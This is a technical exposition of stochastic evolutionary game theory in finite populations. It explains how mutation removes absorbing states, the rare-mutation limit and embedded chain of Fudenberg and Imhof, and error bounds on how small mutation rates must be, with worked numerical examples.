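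When the strategies are neutral, only mutation pulls the population toward an even split, and the fluctuations can still be very large. In the model of Wu and colleagues with β = 0, the product formula gives a flat distribution when μ = 1/(2N + 1). For N = 100, this means that every number of A players from 0 to 100 is equally likely at a mutation rate of about 0.5%. At μ = 0.01, the typical deviation from an even split is still 23% of the population for N = 100, but it falls to 8% for N = 1,000 and 2.5% for N = 10,000. At a fixed mutation rate, the frequencies are therefore steadier in larger populations.

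Raising μ in the population of 100 also narrows the fluctuations, to 9% at μ = 0.1, but only by making behaviour more random. This narrowing has a limit, because even if a coin toss decided each individual's strategy, the fraction playing A would have variance 1/(4N), a typical deviation of 5% for 100 individuals. *Stationary Stability for Evolutionary Dynamics in Finite Populations* (2013) explicitly calculates a stationary distribution with this same variance, and notes that the distribution shrinks to a single point as N goes to infinity.

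Fluctuations carry small populations into absorbing states. In *The prisoners dilemma on a stochastic non-growth network evolution model*, Hatzopoulos and Jensen (2007) simulated cooperators and defectors on a changing network, without mutation. With 2,000 individuals, the two strategies coexisted over a wide range of settings. With 400, some of these settings led to a uniform population, and with 100, coexistence was impossible. They measured a typical fluctuation of about 1/(4√N) in the fraction of cooperators. Adding random noise of that size to the replicator equation roughly reproduced the collapse of small populations, though not in every case. Mutation would let such a population recover after a collapse, but would not by itself prevent collapses.

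A variant of the *voter model* from statistical physics shows that two types can coexist for a long time even when the absorbing states remain. In the standard model, individuals copy a random neighbour's opinion, which amounts to neutral copying. Borile, Maritan and Muñoz (2013), in *The effect of quenched disorder in neutral theories*, gave each voter a fixed leaning towards one of two opinions, with half the voters leaning each way. If the leanings are strong enough, they hold the population near an even split, and the time to consensus grows exponentially with N. Consensus is still absorbing, though, and every finite population eventually reaches it. Removing the absorbing states requires voters to also change their opinion spontaneously at a small rate, which has the same effect as mutation.

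### When mutation fails to give one distribution

With two strategies, mutation in both directions is enough to remove the absorbing states. With more, whether mutation removes them depends on which strategies can mutate into which. *The coalescent in finite populations with arbitrary, fixed structure* (2022) treats mutation as a separate Markov chain whose states are the types. To guarantee a single stationary distribution under neutral drift, it assumes that this chain has only one *closed class*. A closed class is a set of types that can all reach one another through mutations, and from which no mutation leads out.

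Consider three strategies, A, B and C, where A and B mutate into each other.

- If C neither mutates nor arises by mutation, there are two closed classes, {A, B} and {C}. A population of C players stays that way for ever, and once C is extinct it can't return. The long-run behaviour then depends on the starting state and on chance.
- If C can mutate into A but nothing mutates into C, {A, B} is the only closed class. The long-run distribution is unique, but C is absent from it, however high C's payoff is.
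- If A can also mutate into C, all three strategies form one closed class, and every strategy keeps returning.

Selection doesn't change this classification, as long as mutation happens independently of payoffs. Mutation also doesn't have to turn each strategy directly into every other, if a series of mutations can do so. *Evolutionary Minority Games* models players who do well by being in the minority. A strategy is a number between 0 and 1, and mutation adds a small random amount to the number that a player copies, so a series of small changes can lead from any strategy to any other. Imitation alone would leave only the few strategies that happened to survive the early stages, but with mutation the model settles into a distribution that doesn't depend on where it started, with most players near 0 or 1.

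When a game has separate roles, each role's population needs its own mutations. In a game between citizens and inspectors, for example, mutation among the inspectors alone would not bring back crime once every citizen had stopped committing it. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) shows that when every role has mutations, the system can move from any combination of uniform populations to any other by changing one role at a time.

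### Rules that are ergodic without mutation

Aspiration and introspection dynamics avoid absorption without mutation, because individuals can adopt strategies that nobody else is using. Du, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, give the transition probabilities for aspiration dynamics with two strategies, where π* is the target payoff:

T⁺(i) = ((N − i)/N) · 1/(1 + exp[−β(π* − π_B(i))])

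T⁻(i) = (i/N) · 1/(1 + exp[−β(π* − π_A(i))])

T⁺ has no factor i, because a B player can switch to A without seeing an A player. At any finite β, even a satisfied individual sometimes switches, so the population can leave either uniform state. The product formula therefore applies even with μ = 0.

The resulting distribution can differ greatly from the one that copying produces. At β = 0, each chosen individual switches with probability one half, so the number of A players has the same distribution as the number of heads in N fair coin tosses. With N = 100, the population has between 40 and 60 A players 96% of the time and is uniform with probability about 10⁻³⁰. Under neutral copying with μ = 10⁻⁵, it is uniform 99% of the time. Both processes are ergodic and give A an abundance of one half.

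The update rule can also affect which strategy is more common. Du and colleagues found that under weak selection, aspiration and copying favour the same strategy in every two-player game, but can favour different ones when more players interact. In groups of three, let D₀, D₁ and D₂ be A's payoff advantage over B when 0, 1 or 2 of the other members play A. Aspiration dynamics favours A if D₀ + 2D₁ + D₂ is positive. In a large population with rare mutation, pairwise comparison, a copying rule, favours A if D₀ + D₁ + D₂ is positive. If the advantages are −3, 2 and 0, the sums are 1 and −1, so aspiration favours A and pairwise comparison favours B.

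Foster and colleagues compare four update rules and add mutation to each, allowing a mutant to redraw the strategy it already had. They prove that if every defector earns more than every cooperator in the same population, copying with unbiased mutation can't raise average cooperation above one half.

This holds even in a public goods game with r > N, where r is the factor that multiplies contributions and the whole population plays together. Contributing then raises a player's own payoff, but defectors still earn more than contributors because they share the pool without paying. Across 56,000 parameter combinations for the two copying rules, cooperation never exceeded one half. Under introspection, where individuals consider what they themselves would earn by switching, cooperation exceeded one half in 90% of the combinations with r > N. Replacing copying with introspection to avoid adding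 mutation therefore changes the model of behaviour and may change the result.

For some games, introspection has a simple exact solution. In *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026), the games are *additive*, meaning that a player's gain from switching doesn't depend on what the others do. The players then behave like independent biased coins. In a public goods game where each of N players can contribute 1, and a mutant picks either action with equal probability, the long-run probability that a player contributes is

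(1 − μ)/(1 + exp[β(1 − r/N)]) + μ/2

With five players, r = 3 and β = 5, the average share of cooperators is 11.9% without mutation and 15.7% at μ = 0.1. When μ = 0, all five players defect about 53% of the time, but never permanently. In this model, unlike the copying models, the average approaches its mutation-free value as μ approaches 0.

These rules can have absorbing states when β is infinite. Under aspiration dynamics, a population in which everyone meets the target then never changes. Under introspection, nobody makes a switch that lowers their payoff, so both uniform populations are absorbing in a coordination game, and the model needs mutation again. A large finite β can also leave a population practically stuck. In the stag hunt with average payoffs and β = 10, a defector in a population of defectors switches only about once in every 22,000 times it considers cooperating.

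## Where does the population spend its time when mutation is rare?

When mutation is rare, a population spends almost all its time in monomorphic states, where everyone uses the same strategy, because a mutant usually dies out or takes over before the next one appears. The long-run distribution therefore depends on how easily mutants displace each strategy. Theorists study this case by letting the mutation rate approach zero, which is called the *rare-mutation limit*. This makes the calculation much smaller, because there is only one monomorphic state per strategy.

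### The theorem

Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation processes with small mutations*, proved that for K strategies, a K × K matrix gives the limiting share of time in each monomorphic state. They make five main assumptions:

- Without mutation, a strategy that nobody uses stays absent.
- Without mutation, every mixed population eventually becomes uniform.
- When everyone plays strategy i and μ is small, a single mutant playing j appears with probability m_ij·μ per step. The constants m_ij can differ between pairs of strategies, and some can be zero.
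- The probability that several mutants appear in the same step shrinks faster than μ.
- The matrix below has exactly one stationary distribution.

Let φ_ij be the probability that a single j player takes over a population of i players if no further mutation occurs. The matrix is

Λ_ij = m_ij·φ_ij for i ≠ j

Λ_ii = 1 − (the sum of the other entries in row i)

As μ → 0, the probability of every mixed state tends to zero. The probabilities of the monomorphic states tend to the shares λ₁, …, λ_K that add up to 1 and satisfy λΛ = λ. Multiplying every m_ij by the same number leaves these shares unchanged, because it only changes the speed of the process. With uniform mutation in a single population, the limiting shares are therefore the same whether or not a mutant can redraw its own strategy.

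Pairwise comparison and the Moran process satisfy the first two assumptions at any finite β. At infinite β, pairwise comparison can violate the second, because a coexistence game can then keep the population near a mixture forever. The last assumption rules out processes in which no lone mutant can ever take over and leaving any monomorphic state therefore takes several mutations. A later section covers these processes. *Comment on “Imitation processes with small mutations”* (McAvoy, 2015) gives another proof, which also covers processes that have a unique stationary distribution but are not irreducible. An example is the case in the previous section where strategy C can mutate into others but never arises by mutation.

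### The proof

The proof uses the *embedded chain*, which tracks the population only when it is monomorphic and so has K states.

Leaving out the mixed states changes the long-run shares very little when μ is small. As μ falls, the average time a mixed population takes to become uniform again stays bounded, while the wait for the next mutant grows like 1/μ, so the fraction of time spent in mixed states approaches zero. In the two-person example of the previous section, leaving out the mixed states at μ = 0.01 gives shares of 11.6% for B and 88.4% for A, close to the limiting 10% and 90%.

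For the embedded chain to move from "all i" to "all j", a mutation must occur, which has probability of order μ, and the mutant type must then take over. A second mutation during the takeover becomes less likely as μ falls, so the probability of the move, divided by μ, tends to m_ij·φ_ij. Fudenberg and Imhof justify this step by showing that the probability that a mixed episode lasts beyond a given time falls at least exponentially with that time, at a rate that holds for all sufficiently small μ.

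The transition matrix Q of the embedded chain therefore satisfies (Q − I)/μ → Λ − I as μ → 0, where I is the identity matrix. The stationary distribution of Q must then approach a solution λ of λ(Λ − I) = 0, which is unique by assumption.

Only contests between two strategies matter in this limit. For three strategies to be present at once, a second mutant has to appear before the first has died out or taken over. Fudenberg and Imhof describe the population as spending a fraction of order μ of its time with two strategies present, and a still smaller fraction with three or more. Two models that agree whenever two strategies are present therefore have the same limiting distribution, however much they differ when more are present. With K strategies, the modeller needs only K(K − 1) fixation probabilities, or 12 for four strategies. If the number of individuals using a strategy changes by at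 most one per step, the formula for a random walk along a line gives each of these probabilities.

The theorem does not specify how small μ has to be, which the next section covers. In the coexistence game with 100 individuals, where a successful takeover takes about 3 trillion steps, the required rate is far too low to use in a simulation.

The theorem also compares separate processes, each with its own constant mutation rate. *On the occupation measure of evolution models with vanishing mutations* (2026) studies a single process whose mutation rate declines over time. If the rate declines slowly enough, the share of time spent in each state converges to one specific distribution. If it declines quickly, the population can eventually settle on one strategy for good. This happens when the mutation rate at step t is 1/t², because only finitely many mutations ever occur.

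### Two strategies

Suppose A and B mutate into each other at the same rate. Let φ_A be the probability that a lone A mutant takes over a population of B players, and φ_B the probability that a lone B mutant takes over a population of A players. In the long run, the population must switch from A to B as often as from B to A, so

λ_A·φ_B = λ_B·φ_A

Since the two shares add up to 1,

λ_A = φ_A/(φ_A + φ_B) and λ_B = φ_B/(φ_A + φ_B)

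In the stag hunt with 20 individuals, a lone defector is 45 times as likely to take over as a lone cooperator. Both fixation probabilities are tiny, but the share of time spent in each state depends only on their ratio. The population therefore spends 1/46 of its time in full cooperation, which is the 2% in the previous section.

Traulsen and Hauert show that this ratio depends on the payoff differences added up over all mixed states. With average payoffs, and under either pairwise comparison or the Moran process with exponential fitness, the sum simplifies to give

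λ_A/λ_B = exp{β[N(a + b − c − d)/2 + d − a]}

The first term in the square brackets grows with N and favours the strategy that earns more against an even mixture of A and B. In a coordination game, this is the *risk-dominant* strategy. The second term, d − a, does not depend on N and favours the strategy that earns less against itself. It arises because individuals do not play against themselves, so each has one fewer partner of its own kind.

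In the stag hunt, a + b and c + d are both 5, so only the fixed term remains, and it equals −2 at every population size. With β = 1.9 applied to average payoffs, defection is 45 times as common as cooperation even in a population of 20,000, where the break-even point is almost exactly in the middle. In most coordination games a + b differs from c + d, and the term that grows with N determines which strategy is more common once the population is large enough.

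The fixed term can make a harmful behaviour common in a small population. Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues (2006) call this a *spite* effect in *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation*. Suppose strategy A lowers its user's payoff by 1 and the partner's by 10, while B changes neither. An A player would earn 1 more by switching to B, whatever its partner did. But a B player has one more A player among its possible partners than an A player has, so A's payoff minus B's in the same population is −1 + 10/(N − 1). A therefore earns more and has the larger share of time when the population has 10 or fewer individuals, and B does when it has 12 or more.

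*Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) applies the two-state chain to groups in which the factor that multiplies contributions depends on the number of cooperators. Under weak selection, the payoff difference between the strategies depends only on the factor that applies when the whole group cooperates. In a well-mixed population, this follows from adding up payoffs over all mixed states. Across those states, cooperators and defectors are equally often in groups with any given number of contributors from one to n − 1, where n is the group size, so the returns from these groups cancel. The return from a fully cooperative group doesn't cancel, because only cooperators can be in one.

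### Three strategies

Fudenberg and Imhof illustrate the theorem with a game in which each strategy is the best reply to itself:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 earns | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 earns | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 earns | 0.1 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

They use a Moran process in which fitness equals payoff, with all mutations equally likely. For 10 individuals, the formula for fixation probabilities gives

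| Everyone plays | a lone 1 takes over | a lone 2 takes over | a lone 3 takes over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | – | 0.0044 | 0.0052 |
| 2 | 0.0168 | – | 0.0463 |
| 3 | 0.0263 | 0.0033 | – |

Multiplying each entry by the common mutation rate m gives the off-diagonal entries of Λ. With three strategies, the shares have an explicit solution. The share of strategy 1 is proportional to

φ₂₁φ₃₁ + φ₂₁φ₃₂ + φ₃₁φ₂₃

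Each product describes a way for the other two strategies to lead to strategy 1, either directly or through each other. The expressions for strategies 2 and 3 have the same form. The results are

| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N = 10 | 0.716 | 0.061 | 0.223 |
| N = 50 | 0.082 | 0.0 | 0.918 |

With 10 individuals, the population spends 72% of its time in the state where everyone earns 1, although everyone could earn 4. Displacing strategy 1 takes about 208 mutants on average, compared with 68 for strategy 3 and 32 for strategy 2. With 50 individuals, everyone plays strategy 3 more than 90% of the time.

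The reversal has the same cause as the spite effect. Strategy 3 earns 4 against itself but only 0.1 against strategy 1. Because individuals do not play themselves, each has one fewer partner of its own kind, which matters more in a small population. Strategy 3 also earns more than strategy 1 against an even mixture of the two (2.05 compared with 1.5), and this advantage matters more as N grows. A result from 10 individuals would therefore be a poor guide to a larger population, even though mutation is vanishingly rare in both.

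### Why relative mutation rates still matter

It might seem that the details of mutation should stop mattering as mutation disappears. Fudenberg and Imhof show that they do not. In the example above, they made mutation out of strategy 2 a hundred times rarer and left the other rates unchanged:

| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N = 10 | 0.101 | 0.867 | 0.032 |
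| N = 50 | 0.082 | 0.004 | 0.914 |

The change makes each stay at strategy 2 last 100 times as long, without affecting which strategy follows which or how often the population arrives at strategy 2. The weight of strategy 2 relative to the others therefore rises exactly a hundredfold. For 10 individuals, the weights 0.716 : 0.061 : 0.223 become 0.716 : 6.1 : 0.223, which gives strategy 2 its 87% share. For 50 individuals, strategy 2 started with a share of about 0.00004, so it remains rare even after a hundredfold increase.

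With two strategies and unequal mutation rates, the ratio of the shares is

λ_A/λ_B = (m_BA·φ_A)/(m_AB·φ_B)

where m_BA is the relative rate at which B players mutate into A players. Letting μ approach zero shrinks both mutation rates but leaves their ratio unchanged. In the stag hunt, cooperation and defection would have equal shares if defectors mutated 45 times as often as cooperators.

Fudenberg and colleagues found that payoffs usually outweigh a fixed ratio of mutation rates in a large population, because φ_A/φ_B tends to zero or infinity as the population grows. The ratio of mutation rates is most important in small populations or under weak selection. But García and Traulsen (2012) point out in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* that for any finite β and any given population size, some ratio of mutation rates can reverse a disadvantage in the game.

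They also tested how the set of possible mutations affects the outcome in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A strategy consists of three choices: whether to cooperate in the first round, after the partner cooperates, and after the partner defects. This gives eight strategies, including constant defection and *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. When each strategy could mutate into any other, tit-for-tat was the most common over a wide range of selection intensities, and constant defection led only under very strong selection. When a mutation could change only one of the three choices, constant defection overtook tit-for-tat at a much lower selection intensity, and the population spent less time in cooperative states.

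The second scheme is at least as plausible as the first, since it treats a small change in behaviour as easier than a complete one. Conclusions about which behaviour evolves therefore depend partly on an assumption that many models make only for convenience. If mutation represents real experimentation or error, the modeller needs evidence about which changes people make and how often.

### A cycle of three strategies

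In the optional public goods game, where loners stay out for a fixed payoff σ, each strategy can be invaded by another. Traulsen and Hauert consider pairwise comparison with β so large that nobody copies a less successful strategy. Each mutant adopts one of the two strategies absent from the population, with equal probability.

If everyone cooperates, a single defector earns more than the cooperators and is certain to take over, while a single loner earns less and disappears. If everyone defects, a single cooperator would fail, but a single loner takes over because it earns σ while the defectors earn nothing.

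In a population of loners, a single cooperator has nobody to play with and also receives σ, so the number of cooperators is equally likely to rise to two or fall to zero. Two cooperators sometimes end up in the same group and earn more than σ, after which cooperation is certain to spread. A lone cooperator therefore takes over with probability one half. A lone defector also earns σ, but a second defector makes the game possible. Both then do worse than the loners, so defection cannot take over.

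Counting one step per mutant, the transition probabilities are

| From | to all cooperators | to all defectors | to all loners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All cooperators | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| All defectors | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All loners | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

On average, it takes two mutants to end a period of cooperation or defection but four to end a period of loners. The population therefore spends 25% of its time as cooperators, 25% as defectors and 50% as loners. These shares are the same for any r smaller than the group size n and any σ between 0 and r − 1. Without loners, the population would spend practically all its time defecting.

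These shares depend on equal mutation rates. If loners mutated at a tenth of the rate of the others, each period of loners would last ten times as long, and the population would spend 91% of its time as loners. García and Traulsen made this kind of change in a version of the game that also includes punishers, and suggest that loners might avoid joining because it is risky.

### Several populations

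In *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*, Veller and Hayward study games with separate roles. They give each role its own population and apply Fudenberg and Imhof's theorem to the combined system. Each state of the embedded chain specifies one strategy for each population, and each move changes the strategy of one population. With two populations of 20 and four strategies in each, the full process has about 3 million states and the embedded chain has 16.

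The fixation probabilities also become simpler. While a mutant spreads in one population, the others are almost always uniform. Since individuals play only against members of the other populations, the mutant's payoff advantage stays constant as it spreads. If Δ is that advantage, then under pairwise comparison the mutant takes over with probability

(1 − exp[−βΔ])/(1 − exp[−NβΔ])

or 1/N if Δ = 0.

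Veller and Hayward illustrate the method with the *battle of the sexes*. Men and women each choose between ballet and rugby. When both choose ballet, the woman earns 2 and the man 1, and when both choose rugby, the payoffs are the other way round. If they choose differently, both earn 0. Under the Moran process with fitness 1 + β·payoff and N individuals in each population, the relative shares are:

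| Men | Women | Relative share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ballet | Ballet | 1 |
| Rugby | Rugby | 1 |
| Rugby | Ballet | 1/(1 + β)^(N−1) |
| Ballet | Rugby | 1/(1 + 2β)^(N−1) |

With N = 20 and β = 0.1, the two populations choose the same event 91% of the time, and each chooses its own favourite another 7% of the time. They fail to coordinate less often as N or β increases.

These shares stay the same even if the two populations have different mutation rates. Every move and its reverse require a mutation in the same population, so its mutation rate cancels. The rates can matter in other games, such as *matching pennies*, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the populations take turns switching sides in a cycle. Under strong selection, if the population that wins on a mismatch mutates half as often as the other, the coins match two-thirds of the time,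 because that population takes twice as long to switch when it is losing.

Neutral drift can also lead a population away from an equilibrium. Veller and Hayward study a game where player 1 is surly with probability 0.9 and wimpish otherwise, and chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. Player 2 sees only the breakfast and decides whether to fight, which benefits player 2 only against a wimp. In one equilibrium, everyone drinks beer and player 2 would fight anyone who ate quiche. Since nobody eats quiche, a mutant in player 2's population who would not fight quiche eaters gets the same payoff as the rest and can take over by chance. Wimps, who prefer quiche, can then eat it safely. Once they do, fighting quiche eaters becomes advantageous again, and the wimps return to beer. The payoff differences along this path are at most 0.1, so chance often outweighs them in populations below about 20. In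 these small populations, the most common state is one where wimps eat quiche and player 2 fights them, which is not an equilibrium. In larger populations, the beer equilibrium is the most common state.

*Stochastic ultimatum game* (2026) calculates how common fair and spiteful behaviour are by applying the same kind of chain to two populations, one that makes offers and one that accepts or rejects them.

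The chain is also used to rank game-playing programs. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) treats each program as a strategy, uses measured results such as win rates as payoffs, and ranks the programs by the share of time the population spends using each one when mutation is rare. This gives a unique ranking even when A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, although programs in such a cycle may tie. The paper applies the method to versions of the Go program AlphaGo and to programs that play chess-like games, simulated football and poker. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) extends the method to games that unfold over time.

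## How rare must mutation be?

Fudenberg and Imhof's theorem describes what happens as the mutation rate μ approaches zero. A simulation has to use a positive rate, and the theorem does not specify how close to zero that rate must be. McAvoy's comment on their paper reports no error in it and also leaves this question open.

Wu and colleagues calculated how small μ has to be when there are two strategies. In their model, a mutant always switches strategy. If mutants instead redrew their old strategy half the time, every rate below would double.

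### Measuring the error

The embedded chain, which follows the population only from one monomorphic state to the next, assigns no time at all to mixed populations. Wu and colleagues measure the resulting error by the *total variation distance*

d = ½ Σᵢ |P(i) − P₀(i)|

where P(i) is the share of time with i users of A at mutation rate μ, and P₀(i) is its limit as μ → 0. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no state in common. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of states.

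In the earlier two-person example, the shares at μ = 0.01 were 11.1%, 3.7% and 85.1%, and the limiting shares were 10%, 0% and 90%. The differences are 1.1, 3.7 and 4.9 percentage points, so d is about 0.049. At μ = 0.1, d is 0.31.

The distance d is at least the share of time the population is mixed, because the limiting distribution assigns zero probability to mixed states. The error in a strategy's abundance is at most d. In the two-person example at μ = 0.01, that error is 0.03.

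Even when the distance d is small, the relative error for a rare strategy can be large. In the stag hunt with 20 individuals, d is about 0.05 at μ = 0.002, and cooperation has an abundance of 2.9%, compared with 2.2% in the limit. The difference is less than one percentage point but almost a third of the limiting value.

### The theorem

Let ε be the largest error the modeller will accept. For fixed payoffs and a fixed selection intensity β, and for large N, Wu and colleagues derive two conditions:

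- In every two-strategy game except a coexistence game, d is below ε if μ < ε/G₁(N), where G₁ grows like N ln N.
- In a coexistence game, d can be below ε only if μ < ε/G₂(N), where G₂ grows like √N·e^N.

The condition for coexistence games is necessary but not sufficient, so a modeller who meets it still has no guarantee.

The difference comes from how long mutants survive. If a mutant keeps the population mixed for t steps on average, the population is mixed for about μt of the time, as long as μt is small. In dominance and coordination games, t grows no faster than N ln N. In a coexistence game, selection favors whichever strategy is rare, so t grows exponentially in N.

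The proof expands the exact stationary distribution to first order in μ. With the strategies labelled so that B is at least as common as A in the limit, the result is

d ≤ (2C₁ + C₂)·μ

The number C₁ is a sum over all mixed states:

C₁ = Σₖ [1/T⁻(k)] · [T⁺(1)···T⁺(k − 1)] / [T⁻(1)···T⁻(k − 1)]

with the transition probabilities evaluated at μ = 0. Multiplied by μ, it gives the time spent in mixed states relative to the time when everyone plays B. C₂ measures how mutation shifts the balance between the two uniform states, and in large populations it is negligible beside C₁. In a coexistence game, A gains users more easily than it loses them until the population reaches the stable mixture. The ratios T⁺/T⁻ are therefore above 1 over a long stretch of states, and their product becomes enormous.

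The proof also covers the Moran process and other imitation rules if the chance of copying another individual rises smoothly and strictly with that individual's payoff advantage. It does not cover rules under which nobody ever copies a less successful individual.

### From orders of magnitude to usable rates

The order 1/(N ln N) describes only how the permissible mutation rate changes with N. The rate also depends heavily on constants, so 1/(N ln N) is not a cut-off. The table compares the two orders with the mutation rates at which the error reaches 5%, calculated from the product formula for the stationary distribution. The coexistence game is the one used earlier, which gives each player a payoff of 1 if the two choose differently and 0 otherwise, with β = 1.

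| N | 1/(N ln N) | 5% error, neutral strategies | N^(−1/2)·e^(−N) | 5% error, coexistence game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.043 | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 0.0022 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

For neutral strategies, a mutation rate of 1/(N ln N) is far too high. In a population of 100, that rate is μ = 0.0022, so a mutant appears about every 460 steps, while the average neutral mutant keeps the population mixed for 1,035 steps. New mutants therefore tend to arrive before earlier ones have died out or taken over, and the population is mixed about 86% of the time.

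Wu and colleagues give an explicit bound for this case. With β = 0, C₁ is 4N·H_(N−1) and C₂ is zero, so

d ≤ 8N·H_(N−1)·μ

where H_(N−1) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1) is a *harmonic number*, which grows like ln N. For N = 100 it is about 5.18, and the bound is roughly 4,140μ. It guarantees an error below 0.05 only if μ is under about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, a rate 180 times lower than 1/(N ln N). The bound is cautious, since the actual error at that rate is only about 0.012.

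For the coexistence game the simple order errs in the other direction. The table gives 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ for 100 individuals, but 10⁻¹⁴ is low enough for an error of 5%. The reason is that Wu and colleagues set β to 1, treat payoff differences as being of order 1, and write e^N for any exponential whose exponent is proportional to N. Their appendix gives a more detailed expression, and for this game its exponent is (N − 1)/4. A factor of four in the exponent makes a difference of some 30 orders of magnitude here. (The practical conclusion survives: at μ = 10⁻¹⁴ a simulation would wait 100 trillion steps for a single mutant.)

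Selection can also improve the approximation. In the stag hunt with 20 individuals, a mutant keeps the population mixed for about 26 steps on average, compared with 142 for a neutral mutant. The error reaches 5% at μ ≈ 0.002, about five times the mutation rate at which it reaches 5% without selection.

For two strategies, |C₁ + C₂| + C₁ is easy to compute for any process in which i changes by at most one per step, so the orders are not needed. Dividing ε by this number gives a permissible mutation rate. Wu and colleagues compared this estimate with the exact distance in a coordination game with 100 individuals. The estimate became less accurate as β rose, although the error kept the same general dependence on μ.

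### Why N ln N and not N²?

An older rule of thumb for games without stable coexistence requires μN² to be much less than 1. For 100 individuals, the mutation rate must then be well below 10⁻⁴, whereas the threshold 1/(N ln N) is about 20 times higher than that value. Both rules are reasonable, but they are based on different timescales.

The older rule is based on how long a *successful* neutral mutant takes to spread, which is of order N² steps. Under pairwise comparison with 100 individuals, this takes 19,800 steps. If μ is well below 1/N², a second mutation is unlikely during that time.

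The stationary distribution depends on the average lifetime of all mutants, including the many that soon disappear. That average is 2N·H_(N−1), or 1,035 steps for 100 individuals, and is the source of the N ln N. Successful mutants account for only 198 of those steps.

The embedded chain can therefore give accurate long-run shares even when the usual description of rare mutation is false. With 1,000 neutral individuals and μ = 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, the error is 5%. A successful takeover typically lasts about 2 million steps, during which nearly seven further mutations occur. These hardly affect the shares, because takeovers are rare and most of the additional mutants soon vanish. A modeller who also wants to describe individual takeovers should use the stricter N² rule.

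The approximation requires the wait for a mutation to be much longer than the time fixation takes. Wu and colleagues state this correctly in their introduction, but in one sentence of their discussion section they reverse it and write that fixation must take much longer than the time between two mutations.

### Weak selection

The exponential condition for coexistence games assumes that β stays fixed while N grows. Population geneticists often keep the product Nβ constant instead, so selection on each individual weakens as the population grows. Wu and colleagues find that if Nβ is of order one, the N ln N scaling holds for all two-strategy games, including coexistence games.

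In the coexistence game of the table, the exponent becomes β(N − 1)/4. With 100 individuals and β = 0.01, the exponent is about 0.25, and the average lifetime of a mutant is at most 28% longer than under neutrality. At β = 1, the average lifetime is about 4 billion times as long as under neutrality. Whether the approximation will fail therefore depends on how strongly selection holds the population at a stable mixture, as well as on whether the game has one.

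### How modellers check the assumption

The most direct check is to simulate the full process and record how often the population is uniform. *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (Lim, 2020) did this for a game in which an investor hands over part of a stake, the amount is multiplied, and a trustee decides how much to return. The 50 investors and 10 trustees copied only others in the same role. Mutants drew a strategy at random, which could be the one they already had.

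| Mutation rate | Share of time in monomorphic states |
| --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁴ | 98% |
| 10⁻³ | 82% |
| 10⁻² | 15% |

Lim compares these results with 1/(N ln N), which is about 4 × 10⁻³ for the combined population of 60. The rate of 10⁻³ is below this value, and Lim considers it small enough for practical purposes. But the populations were still mixed 18% of the time, so the total variation distance was at least 0.18. The theorem was also derived for one population and two strategies, so the comparison is a rough guide at best.

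A conclusion about which strategy is usually most common may hold even at mutation rates where the embedded chain describes the whole population poorly. At μ = 10⁻², Lim found that populations were uniform only 15% of the time, but the embedded chain still predicted which strategies they used during that time. Lim also recorded the most common strategy at each moment, which is possible even when the population is never uniform. The distribution of these strategies was broadly similar at all mutation rates from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹.

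*Time series* offer a quicker check. *Evolutionary Kuramoto dynamics unravels origins of chimera states in neural populations* applies the approximation to a well-mixed population of coupled oscillators, with μ = 10⁻⁴. Mutations then arise every 10,000 steps on average, and the plotted mutants took over or disappeared in fewer than 800. If all mutants behaved this way, the population would be mixed less than 8% of the time. But a plot can miss the occasional mutant that persists much longer, and if fixation times are as skewed as those Ashcroft and colleagues computed, such mutants can contribute much of the average lifetime.

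A third approach compares the embedded chain's final results with those of simulations. *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* studies groups of n players with 2^(n+2) possible strategies, or 128 for groups of five. Its simulations agreed with the embedded chain over a wide range of mutation rates. This approach tests the quantity the modeller intends to report, but only at the payoffs, population sizes and selection intensities simulated.

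There is no proven threshold for more than two strategies. Wu and colleagues speculate that the N ln N scaling still applies if no set of strategies has a stable mixture. Checking every pair for coexistence is a sensible start, but it can miss stable mixtures of three or more strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, no two strategies coexist, but all three have a stable mixture if a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts.

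### When strategies coexist

According to *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (2020), the rare-mutation assumption is more restrictive than it first appears, because the time a population takes to become uniform again depends on the game. The approximation fails when the population settles into a mixture quickly and leaves it slowly compared with the wait between mutations. A quasi-stationary distribution, the settled pattern of a population that has not yet lost a strategy, is not enough to show that the approximation fails. A population may, according to *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (2025), reach an absorbing state long before it would have settled into that pattern.

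In a game where A earns 2 against B, B earns 1 against A, and each earns 0 against itself, the stable mixture has two-thirds A players. With 100 individuals and β = 1, the population in the embedded chain almost always plays A, because a uniform population of B players is far easier to displace than one of A players. But at μ = 10⁻⁵, the actual abundance of A is about 67%, because the population hardly ever leaves the mixture.

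The remedy is to add the mixture to the reduced chain as a third state. Under pairwise comparison, the moves that matter are:

- When everyone plays A, a B mutant appears with probability μ per step and has about a 62% chance of spreading far enough to establish the mixture. At μ = 10⁻⁵ the uniform state therefore lasts about 160,000 steps.
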